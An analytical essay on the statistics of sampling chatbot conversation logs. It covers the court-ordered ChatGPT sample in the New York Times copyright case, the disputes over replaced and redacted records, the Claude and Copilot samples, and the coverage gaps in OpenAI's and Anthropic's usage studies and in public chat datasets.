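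None of these checks can detect missing records that no outsider ever saw. A new TikTok video can take 48 hours to appear in the Research API, so a video that TikTok removes on its first day may never appear there. Bekavac and Mayer could detect such videos only because their test account had recorded them at the time. Usually only the user and the company see a chatbot conversation. To check a sample of chat logs, outsiders would need conversations they already knew about, either from test conversations that auditors run or from users who donate their histories, but someone who used a chatbot to plan a crime is unlikely to donate the record.

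## Court-ordered samples of ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot conversations

A court can obtain conversations that no user would donate. The largest sample of this kind comes from a copyright case in New York. The New York Times sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers later brought similar suits. The publishers allege that the companies copied their articles to train AI models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces those articles for users. In May 2024 they asked for the ChatGPT logs related to their work, to find out how often ChatGPT had reproduced it.

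OpenAI replied that it couldn't readily search for them. In a November objection to the court, OpenAI (2025) explained that ChatGPT users hold hundreds of millions of conversations a month, and that the company compresses these logs before moving them to offline storage. Only a few details of each conversation, such as its date, stay searchable after that. To find every mention of The New York Times, OpenAI would have to decompress billions of conversations. The two sides agreed to decompress a sample instead and draw conclusions from it about the rest.

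### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

The publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, and OpenAI offered 20 million in June. The publishers then asked the court for 120 million, but eventually accepted 20 million and reserved the right to ask for more. OpenAI's main technical objection was cost, which it said rose with every additional record.

The sample size needed depended on how rare the relevant conversations were. The publishers and their expert estimated that these made up between 0.001% and 0.006% of all ChatGPT conversations, according to a December filing by OpenAI (2025). With those rates, the formula for rare events gives the 95% margin of error for each proposal, assuming a simple random draw.

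| Sample | Relevant at 0.001% | Margin | Relevant at 0.006% | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 200 | 14% | 1,200 | 6% |
| 120 million | 1,200 | 6% | 7,200 | 2% |
| 1.4 billion | 14,000 | 2% | 84,000 | 0.7% |

A sample of 20 million conversations is large enough to estimate a single overall rate, since a copyright case is unlikely to depend on whether that rate is 14% higher or lower. But the Times also wanted to document how the problem had changed over 23 months, as The Decoder reported. If the relevant conversations were spread evenly, a sample of 20 million would contain only 9 to 52 for each month, with margins of error of 66% to 27%. A sample of 120 million would reduce those margins to between 27% and 11%. Measuring the trend was therefore a good statistical reason for the publishers to ask for more conversations.

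### How the publishers picked the records

Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had given the publishers a list of conversations, with some metadata about each one but not its text. In August the publishers sent back a list of nearly 20 million they had selected, and OpenAI began to retrieve them.

OpenAI has also described the 20 million as a random sample of conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Both descriptions are true if the publishers had a computer pick entries from the list at random, but neither includes the rule the publishers used to choose the records.

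The publishers probably couldn't have hand-picked conversations that helped their case. If the list contained only dates and similar details, they couldn't have known what any conversation was about. But they could have taken more conversations from some months than from others. They say they selected the sample carefully to represent all of ChatGPT's output as far as possible, which might mean they fixed a number for each month.

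In that case the overall rate would need weighting by month, just as a sample with too many consumer accounts needs weighting by account type. Only someone who knows the selection rule and the monthly totals could calculate those weights.

### The orders to hand over the sample

In October 2025 the publishers demanded all 20 million conversations. OpenAI refused and proposed to search the sample and hand over only what was relevant. It would use search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that also appear in the publishers' articles. For everything else, the parties could rely on labels assigned by software instead of reading the conversations.

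Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, sided with the publishers. Her order, issued on 10 November, required OpenAI to produce the entire sample with personal details removed. She declined to reconsider in December, finding that conversations that reproduced articles were relevant to the publishers' claims and that the rest were relevant to OpenAI's defence that people mostly use ChatGPT for other things. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome option.

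OpenAI had a strong point about privacy, since the publishers themselves estimated that at least 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with their articles. But a search for relevant conversations might miss some, such as one where ChatGPT reproduced an article with a few words changed. If OpenAI had handed over only 300 matching conversations out of 20 million, the publishers could have calculated a match rate, but they couldn't have checked the other 19,999,700 for missed matches. With the full sample, each side could run its own search and compare results.

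### Conversations that were never on the list

The sample covered only ChatGPT's consumer service. It left out customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Business, and users of OpenAI's API. OpenAI says it does not control the Enterprise logs. The publishers allege that OpenAI destroyed nearly all of its API logs.

It also left out many consumer conversations. ChatGPT has a Temporary Chat feature for conversations that users don't want to keep, and users can delete ordinary ones. The publishers allege that OpenAI destroyed billions of such conversations after the Times sued. Their share of all conversations is blacked out in the public court papers.

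In January 2025, Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. On 13 May, in *Order* (Wang, 2025), she told OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on. According to the Southern District of New York's *Order* (2025), OpenAI objected that it already had tens of billions of conversations, so the few it had destroyed could not materially help the publishers. It called the publishers' claims about the missing conversations speculation.

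The number of surviving conversations doesn't show whether the deleted ones were similar. Suppose OpenAI kept 10 billion conversations with one match per million, and deleted one billion with ten per million. Each group would contain 10,000 matches. Someone who read all 10 billion surviving conversations would find only half of the matches and would estimate a rate of 1.0 per million instead of 1.8. Deleted conversations might differ because a user who got around a paywall has a reason to delete the evidence, but OpenAI is right that this is a guess, and the surviving logs can't confirm it.

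OpenAI keeps recent logs, including conversations marked for deletion, in searchable tables for 30 days before it deletes or compresses them. A search of these tables could therefore compare the conversations that users delete with those they keep. When the court ordered a sampling exercise to investigate the lost data, OpenAI searched an extended version of the tables. This exercise is the closest the case comes to checking a sample against the complete record, but the results are redacted in the publishers' account of it.

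### Replaced records

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted 17 media organisations behind the motion, which accuses OpenAI of withholding evidence and acting in bad faith. The details that follow are allegations from the publishers' joint brief (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

The publishers allege that OpenAI allowed more than a million of the conversations they had selected to be deleted, despite the May 2025 order, and replaced them with others. In January 2026 OpenAI's lawyers told them that it had replaced another 731,402 because of a "processing error". The publishers say these changes left the sample with too few conversations in which ChatGPT had retrieved web pages to answer a question. Those conversations matter to them because ChatGPT may have used their current articles.

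The publishers put the total at 10% of the sample, or more than two million conversations. Their itemised figures add up to about 1.73 million, or 8.7%, if "more than a million" means just over a million. An earlier New York Daily News article, *Newspapers seek sanctions over allegations OpenAI deleted key evidence*, also puts the number of deleted conversations at more than a million, but the newspaper is one of the plaintiffs.

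Replacing a lost record keeps the sample at its planned size but doesn't make up for what was in it. Suppose the replacements resemble the conversations that survived. If w is the share of the sample that OpenAI replaced, and the lost conversations were k times as likely as the others to contain a match, then:

true rate / estimated rate = 1 + w(k − 1)

With w at 8.7% and k at 5, the true rate is 1 + 0.087 × 4, or about 1.35 times the estimate, so an estimate of 100 matches should have been 135. If the lost conversations were only twice as likely to contain a match, the true rate would be about 1.09 times the estimate. For it to be ten times the estimate, the lost conversations would have to be more than 100 times as likely to contain a match.

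This limits what the replacements could have hidden. They could easily make a precise estimate wrong, since a 35% error is well outside the 14% margin for 200 relevant conversations, but they could hardly make a very rare event look common.

The sample has too few conversations that used web retrieval. Weighting could correct this if OpenAI disclosed how many of all its conversations used retrieval, but not if the lost retrieval conversations also differed from the surviving ones, for example because the processing error affected long answers most. The OpenAI witness's explanation of the error is redacted.

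We know about the replacements only because the publishers had sent OpenAI a list of the conversations they wanted. If OpenAI had drawn the 20 million itself in late 2025, the deleted conversations would not have been available, and none would have needed replacing. The publishers could also use the list to test whether the lost conversations cluster in particular months, because they still have the metadata for them.

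The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from using the sample for any purpose, and to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs contain substantial copying. They want to keep using the sample themselves, as examples of how ChatGPT works rather than as a representative set. This distinction is sound because one conversation is enough to prove that ChatGPT can do something, but estimating how often it does so requires a representative sample.

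OpenAI opposed the motion in mid-August. It accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It also pointed to the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent producing evidence. Mealey's' *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) adds that OpenAI described its conduct as routine in a heavily contested case. Neither summary includes a response to the figures for replaced conversations. The motion was still pending in September. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a selective list of developments through the end of October 2026, mentions no ruling on it.

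### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI first delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, after an AI tool had blacked out personal details. The tool made more than 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 per conversation. At a hearing in January, Wang called the data "unusable" and asked how such a number was possible. OpenAI said it had added to the tool's normal rules, and elsewhere described the redactions as "intentionally robust". It supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

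Redaction can destroy evidence without changing the number of records. Programs that detect whether ChatGPT copied an article usually look for a run of identical words, and one masked word breaks the run. If each word has a chance q of being masked, independently of the others, a passage of n words survives intact with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows. Long retweet chains disappeared from samples of tweets for the same reason.

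| Share of words masked | 16-word passage survives | 29-word passage survives | 43-word passage survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 75% | 65% |
| 5% | 44% | 23% | 11% |
| 19% | 3% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

The 29- and 43-word lengths are those of the longest verbatim copies the experts eventually found. The last row shows what 950 single-word redactions would do to a 5,000-word conversation. ChatGPT logs are often longer than that, according to The Decoder's report of the dispute.

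News articles are full of names, so a tool that hides personal details is more likely to mask words in a news passage than in a recipe. The publishers say that even the January version still masked some of their own names and web addresses, which made it harder to search for conversations that mentioned them. A program that skips over masked words would recover some of the matches but would also produce more false ones.

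OpenAI had reason to be cautious. In December it had warned the court that removing names, contact details and identifying numbers doesn't make a conversation private, since someone may still describe their finances or immigration status in detail. Heavier masking protects such users better but destroys more evidence. If OpenAI had searched for copied passages before masking the text, the masking wouldn't have affected the count, but the publishers would have had to trust the search.

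### The pool of 78 million

The publishers also allege that OpenAI had a much larger set of conversations. According to their account of testimony by Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee, the company had gathered 78 million ChatGPT conversations by June 2023 and removed personal details from them. The publishers say that OpenAI could search this set, and another of 10 million, while it was telling the court that it had no system for searching large numbers of logs. They say this claim pushed them into accepting a sample of 20 million.

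OpenAI denies that it hid the pool of 78 million conversations. In May 2026 it told the publishers that the pool had been available to them since April 2025, on the computer where they inspected its training data. The publishers reply that, if that is true, OpenAI buried the conversations there and then spent months arguing against handing them over.

OpenAI had also argued that the pool would add nothing new. It told the court that the pool's conversations came from "the same universe" as the sample, because they had all been logged in the sample's source too. But two sets from the same source can differ. January's tweets are all in the complete log for the year, for example, but they can't show what people tweeted in December. If OpenAI had gathered the pool by June 2023, it contains no conversations from the last 17 months of the sample's period. According to the publishers, neither set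 contains any conversations with web retrieval.

In the same filing, OpenAI called the sets "non-representative" and incomplete, which is probably the better description. They could still help find examples of copying or check the sample's results for early 2023, but their size doesn't make them a substitute for a random sample.

### Twenty-four matches

In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to decide the case without a trial. As evidence that ChatGPT rarely copies articles, OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that its expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations. That rate, 1.2 per million, is far below the 10 to 60 per million that the publishers had expected to be relevant, but a conversation can be relevant without containing a verbatim copy.

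With only 24 matches, the exact 95% interval for the count is about 15 to 36, or 0.8 to 1.8 per million. If the lost conversations had five times the normal rate, the correct count would have been about 32, which is still inside that interval. So the dispute over replaced records can't change the finding that verbatim copies are rare in the conversations OpenAI kept. The redactions could matter more, because they can hide copies throughout the sample.

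A low rate can also mean a large number of copies. At 1.2 per million, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 verbatim copies, or between 7,700 and 17,900 if we allow for chance. OpenAI emphasises the rate because it argues in its defence that copying isn't what ChatGPT is for, but a publisher seeking damages would care more about the number of copies.

OpenAI also lists match rates from the publishers' experts, ranging from 1.1 per million conversations for the Times and the Daily News group down to 0.02 per million for The Intercept. The Intercept's rate would mean 0.4 of a match in the 20 million conversations, so it must come from a larger set, and the rates aren't directly comparable.

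The experts' opening reports listed a total of 68 alleged copies in 108 million conversations, which equals the sample plus the two pools of 78 million and 10 million. If the 68 include the 24 matches from the sample, the pools produced at most 44 in 88 million, or 0.5 per million, less than half the sample's rate. If the copies were spread evenly over all 108 million conversations, the sample would contain about 13, and 24 is more than three standard deviations above that.

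So chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The experts may have used different search methods on different sets, or ChatGPT may have copied more after June 2023. Web retrieval, which only the sample includes, could also explain the gap. Whatever the reason, the comparison weakens OpenAI's argument that the pools could add nothing to the sample.

OpenAI's expert also tested the models directly, with prompts about 710 randomly selected articles. None of the more than 68,000 answers contained a verbatim copy. By the same method as before, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 54 per million for prompts of that kind, about 45 times the rate the expert found in the logs of real conversations. The test is informative because every prompt concerned a news article, but it is much too small to confirm a rate that low.

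In the parallel case brought by book authors, OpenAI says at most 0.7 logs per million reproduced text from their books, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026).

### Five million exchanges with Claude

When Wang ordered OpenAI to produce its sample, she cited *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers are suing the maker of the chatbot Claude. In May 2025, a California court required Anthropic to produce a sample of five million records in that case. OpenAI objected that the precedent didn't fit because Anthropic had offered to hand over the entire sample voluntarily and the court had never had to weigh users' privacy against the publishers' needs.

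Each of Anthropic's records was a single prompt with Claude's answer, whereas each of OpenAI's was a whole conversation, as OpenAI stressed in the filing covered by *OpenAI slams court order* (Brodkin, 2025). Comparing 20 million records with five million therefore understates the difference in size between the samples.

How much larger depends on how similar the exchanges within a conversation are. If n conversations have m exchanges each, and r is the correlation between exchanges in the same conversation, they give about as much information about the rate per exchange as this number of separately drawn exchanges:

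effective number = n × m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If ChatGPT conversations average five exchanges, the sample is equivalent to 100 million separate exchanges when those within a conversation are unrelated (r = 0), 33 million when r is 0.5, and 20 million when those within a conversation are all alike (r = 1). Even the lowest figure is four times the size of the Claude sample.

If Claude reproduced lyrics in 1.2 of every million exchanges, a sample of five million exchanges would contain six examples on average, with a margin of error of about 80%. Even if the sample contained none, the true rate could be as high as 0.7 per million. A sample of that size can show that copying is rare but can't measure the rate precisely.

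A sample of single exchanges can also miss copying that is spread across a conversation. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the first two lines of a song, then types "go on" until it has supplied the whole text. No answer contains more than two lines, and most of the prompts don't mention the song. Someone reading the whole conversation would see that the chatbot had reproduced the entire lyrics, but someone reading a random sample of exchanges would probably see at most one of the answers and might not count it as a copy.

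The measured rate of copying also depends on whether the sample consists of whole conversations or single exchanges. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains copying. If the copying is spread over ten exchanges, a random sample of exchanges is about ten times as likely to include some of it as if it were confined to one. Both rates are legitimate, but a court would have to convert one into the other before comparing Claude's with ChatGPT's. Sampling single exchanges protects privacy better, because each one reveals less about the person who wrote it.

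### Copilot chats chosen by keyword

Microsoft's sample in the New York case consists of 8.2 million conversations with its chatbot, Copilot, chosen because they mentioned the publishers' websites. It wasn't meant to be representative. Of these conversations, 59,545 shared 16 or more words with news content. The Copilot evidence has become more important since September 2026, because the publishers are now seeking judgment on chatbot outputs against Microsoft only. They consider the same claims against OpenAI premature until the court rules on sanctions, as PPC Land (2026) reports.

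Of the Copilot conversations, 0.73%, or one in 138, had a match. That is about 6,000 times the rate of verbatim copying that OpenAI's expert found in ChatGPT's logs, but the comparison means little because the Copilot set came only from conversations that mentioned news sites, while the ChatGPT set came from all consumer conversations. The standards for a match may also differ. Sixteen shared words could be a quotation from a politician that dozens of newspapers printed, or text that the user had pasted in.

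Microsoft argues that the selection makes the small number of matches more telling. If fewer than 1% of the conversations most likely to contain copied news actually do, then the share among all Copilot conversations must be lower still. To test this, let s be the share of all conversations that the keyword search selected, a the match rate among those, and b the match rate among the rest:

overall rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

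If b is lower than a, the overall rate must also be lower than a, and Microsoft is right. It is very likely that b is lower, because most people who use a chatbot without mentioning a news site are asking about something else, such as a spreadsheet or a holiday. It would be strange if more than one in 138 of those conversations contained a passage from a newspaper.

The argument works for the rate but not for the number of copies. Every match outside the selection adds to the total, so 59,545 is the minimum. Suppose Copilot had another billion conversations, with a match in one of every 10,000. These would add 100,000 matches, bringing the true total to nearly 160,000. The overall rate would be 0.016%, far below 0.73%, as Microsoft predicts, but the selection would have missed almost two thirds of the copies.

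The selection is also likely to miss answers that reproduce an article without naming the source, because it includes only conversations that mention a publisher's website. OpenAI's expert examined the 68 alleged copies in its case and judged that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them. If Copilot behaves similarly, the search may have missed few copies for this reason. But the source can be obvious because the user gave the article's title, which a search for web addresses would not detect.

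OpenAI proposed running a keyword search on a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations that already represented a larger set, so dividing the number of matches by 20 million would have given a minimum rate for that set. The 8.2 million Copilot conversations were instead selected by searching for mentions of certain websites, so dividing by 8.2 million gives a rate only among conversations that mention those sites. Calculating a rate for Copilot as a whole would also require knowing how many other conversations there were and how many matches they contained.

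Microsoft could supply the missing figure by randomly sampling the conversations that the search left out. If a sample of one million contained no matches, the match rate among all those left out would be at most about 3.7 per million. A billion of them could then contain no more than about 3,700 matches, and the keyword search would have found at least 94% of the total.

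## Who is missing from OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage studies

OpenAI and Anthropic also sample their own logs without a court order, to publish studies of how people use their chatbots. These studies leave out much of the same traffic as the court samples. The gaps matter little for estimating how often people ask for recipes, but they could badly mislead an auditor estimating how often a chatbot does harm.

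### OpenAI's sample

In the best-known study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used AI classifiers to label what they call a "representative sample" of ChatGPT conversations. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing accounted for nearly 80% of them. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total.

The conversations date from May 2024 to mid-2025, but published counts differ. OpenAI's summary of the study gives 1.5 million conversations. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations, so OpenAI's figure may be a count of messages.

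OpenAI now publishes similar figures regularly in a series called Signals. *Download data and methodology* describes an edition covering July 2024 to December 2025, which uses a random sample of 100,000 conversations from each month, or 1.8 million in total. That is enough to estimate how much people use ChatGPT for writing. But a search of the same data for a harm that occurs once in 10,000 messages should find only about ten cases a month, with a margin of error of about 60%.

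The 2025 study drew conversations at random and then picked one message from each. Signals draws messages directly, so a conversation with 20 messages counts ten times as much as a conversation with two. OpenAI notes that this changed some of the reported shares.

The change of method could greatly alter a safety estimate. Suppose that 90 of every 100 conversations are quick two-message questions and the other ten are 20-message role-plays. With the older method, role-play makes up 10% of the sample. With the newer one, it makes up 200 of 380 messages, or 53%. If chatbots do more harm in long conversations, the newer method will produce a higher rate of harm from the same log.

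Signals also needs weighting because OpenAI draws its messages from a table that is already a sample of the log, and the share of logged messages in that table has varied over time. OpenAI adjusts the weights to match total message volumes, but a correct total doesn't show what the missing messages contained, just as Twitter's count of withheld tweets didn't show what was in them.

### Users and chats left out of the ChatGPT studies

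The 2025 study and Signals cover only consumer accounts. Both exclude users who opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages and users with banned or deactivated accounts. United Nations University notes that the study also left out under-18s and people who used ChatGPT without logging in. Signals also excludes deleted conversations.

For most of these groups, the missing use could plausibly be either riskier or safer than the rest.

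| Left out | Why it might be riskier (estimate too low) | Why it might be safer (estimate too high) |
|---|---|---|
| Banned and deactivated accounts | OpenAI bans people for misuse | Some users simply closed their accounts |
| Deleted conversations | People may delete evidence | People may delete harmless chats for privacy |
| Users who opted out of training | People planning harm may want less scrutiny | Professionals may want to protect clients' data |
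| Under-18s | Bad advice may do them more damage | They may mostly want help with homework |
| Logged-out users | OpenAI can't easily ban them | They may mostly ask short factual questions |
| Business and education accounts | Mistakes at work can affect many people | Employers may monitor use |

Banned accounts are the clearest case, and the formula for replaced records in the New York lawsuit also applies to them. If banned accounts held 0.1% of all conversations, and those conversations were 1,000 times as likely to be harmful as other accounts' conversations, the true rate of harm would be 1 + 0.001 × 999, or about 2, times the estimate. Excluding that 0.1% would therefore remove about half of all harmful conversations.

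This exclusion can also create a false trend. OpenAI needs time to notice misuse, and banning an account also removes its older messages from the samples. Suppose the true rate of harmful conversations is 10 per 100,000 in every month, and OpenAI draws the samples for all 18 months at once, shortly after the last month ends. Bans might have removed half of the harmful conversations from July 2024 but only a tenth of those from December 2025. The estimate would then rise from about 5 per 100,000 to about 9. Researchers who search Twitter's archive for old abuse have the same problem.

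Minors are excluded based on the age they declare, so a 15-year-old who claims to be 20 stays in the sample. OpenAI's methods page doesn't mention Temporary Chats, but OpenAI doesn't train its models on them. If the table behind Signals holds only conversations available for training, Temporary Chats are missing too.

OpenAI acknowledges that its figures probably underrepresent business and technical use, since they also leave out Codex, its coding agent. It publishes a separate series on business customers, which *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) lists alongside the consumer data. Combining the two into one rate would require knowing each one's share of all use.

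### How Clio samples and groups conversations

Anthropic's studies rely on Clio, a tool for finding patterns in conversations without people reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the main steps:

1. Draw a random sample of conversations.
2. Have Claude answer a question about each one, such as what the user wanted, without including private details.
3. Turn each answer into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers.
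4. Group the answers using k-means, an algorithm that puts every item in the cluster whose average is closest to it.
5. Drop clusters that have too few conversations or too few accounts.
6. Have Claude name and describe the remaining clusters and arrange them into broader categories.
7. Have Claude remove any cluster whose description still contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues drew 1 million conversations from 17 to 24 October 2024 for their overall picture of Claude use, giving each conversation an equal chance of selection. To compare languages, they instead sampled Claude's replies, kept the latest sampled reply from each conversation, and gave Clio the transcript up to that reply. Longer conversations were therefore more likely to be included, but Clio often saw only part of them. If the first harmful reply in a 20-reply conversation is the 15th, a randomly chosen reply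 has only a 30% chance of coming late enough for Clio to see the harm.

All the published results came from Claude's Free and Pro plans. Tamkin and colleagues left out business plans, API customers and organisations with zero-retention agreements.

### What the minimum cluster size hides

The minimum cluster size protects privacy, since a cluster of only three people might identify them. It also hides rare behaviour. Suppose a study covers 250,000 conversations and a cluster needs at least 50 of them. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 25 times, too few for its own cluster.

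Those 25 conversations may still be counted in the results, in a cluster with a different label. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so a few requests for dangerous chemistry could end up in a large cluster about chemistry homework. According to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to release, so a published cluster can combine different activities.

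In a larger sample of a million conversations, the same harm would appear about 100 times and could pass the threshold of 50 conversations. But it still wouldn't qualify if one person were responsible for all 100, because a cluster must also include enough different accounts.

Anthropic doesn't apply these minimums when its own safety staff use Clio. This is how they found a network of automated accounts whose requests for search-engine keywords looked harmless individually. Tamkin and colleagues won't publish the number of clusters they use, because it could help someone work out how much coordinated abuse would go unnoticed. An outside auditor who sees only the published clusters therefore knows less about rare harm than Anthropic does.

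In 2026, Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside groups design studies with it: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers received clusters and counts, but not the conversations themselves. Anthropic altered or removed clusters covering 3% to 4.3% of the conversations in each study. Anthropic (2026) says it shared most of the clusters about misuse but held back details of how users got around its safeguards.

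After Imperial College London tested the privacy of the results, Anthropic decided to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. The testers had not identified any user, but they had linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. The higher minimum will protect privacy better but also hide more of the rare behaviour.

### What Clio's validation tests

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations, which they had Claude write so that they would know the topics in advance. The conversations covered 20 topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488, all on harmful or unethical subjects, its accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute some of the drop to Claude's tendency to avoid writing or discussing such material.

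This is good evidence that Clio can sort ordinary conversations by topic. But Claude wrote the test conversations and did much of the sorting, so they may have been easier for it to sort than real ones, which can be rambling or full of slang. The harmful topics (such as requests for advice on academic cheating, which made up 3.9% of the second set) were also far more common than in real use, so the test doesn't show how well Clio finds a topic that makes up 0.01% of a sample.

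People also checked Claude's summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Anthropic's safety systems had flagged half of the conversations. The usual mistake was leaving out some requests in a long conversation, generally the less harmful ones. Clio assigns each conversation to only one cluster, but Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, cover several topics.

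Clio did not have to judge Claude's behaviour or the user's feelings in any of these tests. Anthropic warns that Clio tends to exaggerate problems when it makes such judgements, partly because it is instructed to prefer clear descriptions of harm. It might describe legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice", for example. Claude will also find a problem in every conversation if the question requires it to name one. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories, rather than these clusters, to estimate how common a harm is.

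Clio can miss rare harms and exaggerate common ones, and its accuracy score doesn't show which error is larger. The score also doesn't depend on whose conversations Anthropic sampled, because it was measured on artificial ones. Clio would still sort 94% of those correctly if all the real conversations came from one country.

### Consumers, businesses and coding agents

Anthropic uses the same approach for its Economic Index, its reports on how people use Claude, especially at work. Unlike the Clio paper, recent reports include businesses. Anthropic (2026) says its Claude.ai sample represents consumers, while its API sample comes mostly from businesses. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026) lists the samples for the January report as about 1 million Claude.ai conversations and 1 million API transcripts, all from November 2025.

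The samples are the same size even though the services may not be, so a combined harm rate would again have to weight each service by its real volume.

The API sample includes only requests sent directly to Anthropic, so it leaves out customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud service.

Anthropic (2026) began sampling some conversations every day for its latest report, from June 2026. Earlier reports each used a single seven-day period. A full week includes both weekdays, when about 35% of conversations are personal, and weekends, when almost 50% are, but it can give undue weight to a passing event. Tax questions were about eight times as common on 14 and 15 April, around the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May. A seven-day sample that included both days would have tripled their apparent share, even if the other five days were normal. A brief wave of misuse could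 distort a safety estimate in the same way, or be missed entirely if it fell between two sampling periods.

The June report also compares ordinary chats with sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When people write a blog post or article, the median conversation has 13 exchanges in chat or in Cowork, a product for longer tasks, while the median Claude Code session has one human prompt. Claude Code sessions also use Anthropic's larger Opus models more often, 54% of the time compared with 10%. Researchers therefore can't simply apply a harm rate measured on chats to agents, which do more without anyone checking each step.

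Consumer samples of Claude Code can be narrower still. METR's study included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. OpenAI's figures also exclude people who opt out.

Even a fair sample of sessions may not represent users. Anthropic linked the logs to a survey of about 9,700 users and left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes this gap to managers using Claude for other things. Guessing users' jobs from their conversations would therefore miss most of the managers.

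### Conversations that leave no record

A provider may still have conversations that its study left out. When users opt out of training, OpenAI stops using their new conversations to train its models, but it may still have the records. If so, it could sample them separately and publish only a harm rate. A provider could do the same with business conversations that it stores but leaves out of its reports.

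Auditors have less time to sample conversations that users delete. A sample from OpenAI's 30-day tables can include conversations deleted just before it was drawn, but those conversations can't be sampled two months later.

Some organisations have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider agrees not to store their prompts or the model's answers after the model has replied. According to Tamkin and colleagues, Anthropic leaves out these customers even when its safety staff run Clio on API traffic. Tamkin and colleagues call them "trusted organizations", so they may well be safer than average, but nobody can confirm this later by sampling logs, because the logs aren't kept.

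Weighting can't correct for unrecorded conversations, because they have no chance of being selected. But we can still work out how far off an estimate could be. Suppose that 5% of a provider's conversations leave no record, and that one in 10,000 of the stored ones is harmful. The overall rate could then be anywhere from about one in 10,500, if none of the unrecorded conversations are harmful, to about one in 20, if all of them are. The higher rate is absurd, but we can't rule it out from the logs. If unrecorded conversations are ten times as likely to be harmful as stored ones, which is a more plausible guess, the overall rate is 1.45 times the estimate from stored conversations.

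A provider could measure such traffic only while handling it. If the contract allowed, it could run a harm classifier on each answer, add the result to a running total and discard the text.

### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Researchers who can't see a provider's logs often use public collections instead. WildChat contains conversations from people who used a free chatbot based on ChatGPT and agreed to share their chats for research. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations, mostly from a website where visitors try out and compare chatbots from different developers.

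Both collections attract particular kinds of people. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on them and found that WildChat had many requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test what chatbots could do or would refuse, including a large cluster titled "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content". A harm rate from LMSYS-Chat-1M would probably overstate the rate for an ordinary chatbot, while one from a provider's sample without banned users would probably understate it.

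| Source | Period | People | Prominent uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT study | 2024–2025 | Logged-in adults with consumer accounts | Practical guidance 28.3%, writing 28.1%, seeking information 21.3% |
| Clio study of Claude.ai | October 2024 | Free and Pro users | Web and mobile development 10.4%, content creation 9.2%, academic research and writing 7.2% |
| WildChat | 2023–2024 | People who accepted free access in return for sharing | Coding, prompts for image generators |
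| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 2023 | Visitors to a site for comparing chatbots | Coding, tests of chatbots' limits |

The ChatGPT percentages come from *What ChatGPT Users Want*, and those for Claude.ai from a list by the software developer Willison.

Some of the differences come from the categories. Writing seems three times as common on ChatGPT (28.1%) as content creation is on Claude.ai (9.2%). But Claude.ai's list has separate entries for academic research and writing (7.2%), translation (4.5%) and digital marketing (3.7%). If all four categories count as writing, Claude.ai's total is 24.6%, and the gap shrinks from 19 percentage points to 3.5. Not all academic research is writing, so the real gap is probably larger than 3.5 points, but most of the original gap may be due to labels.

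Differences between datasets can also come from when they were collected. In the ChatGPT study, information-seeking grew from about 14% of conversations in June 2024 to 24% in June 2025. A ten-point gap between a collection from 2023 and a sample from late 2024 could therefore arise without any difference in who took part.

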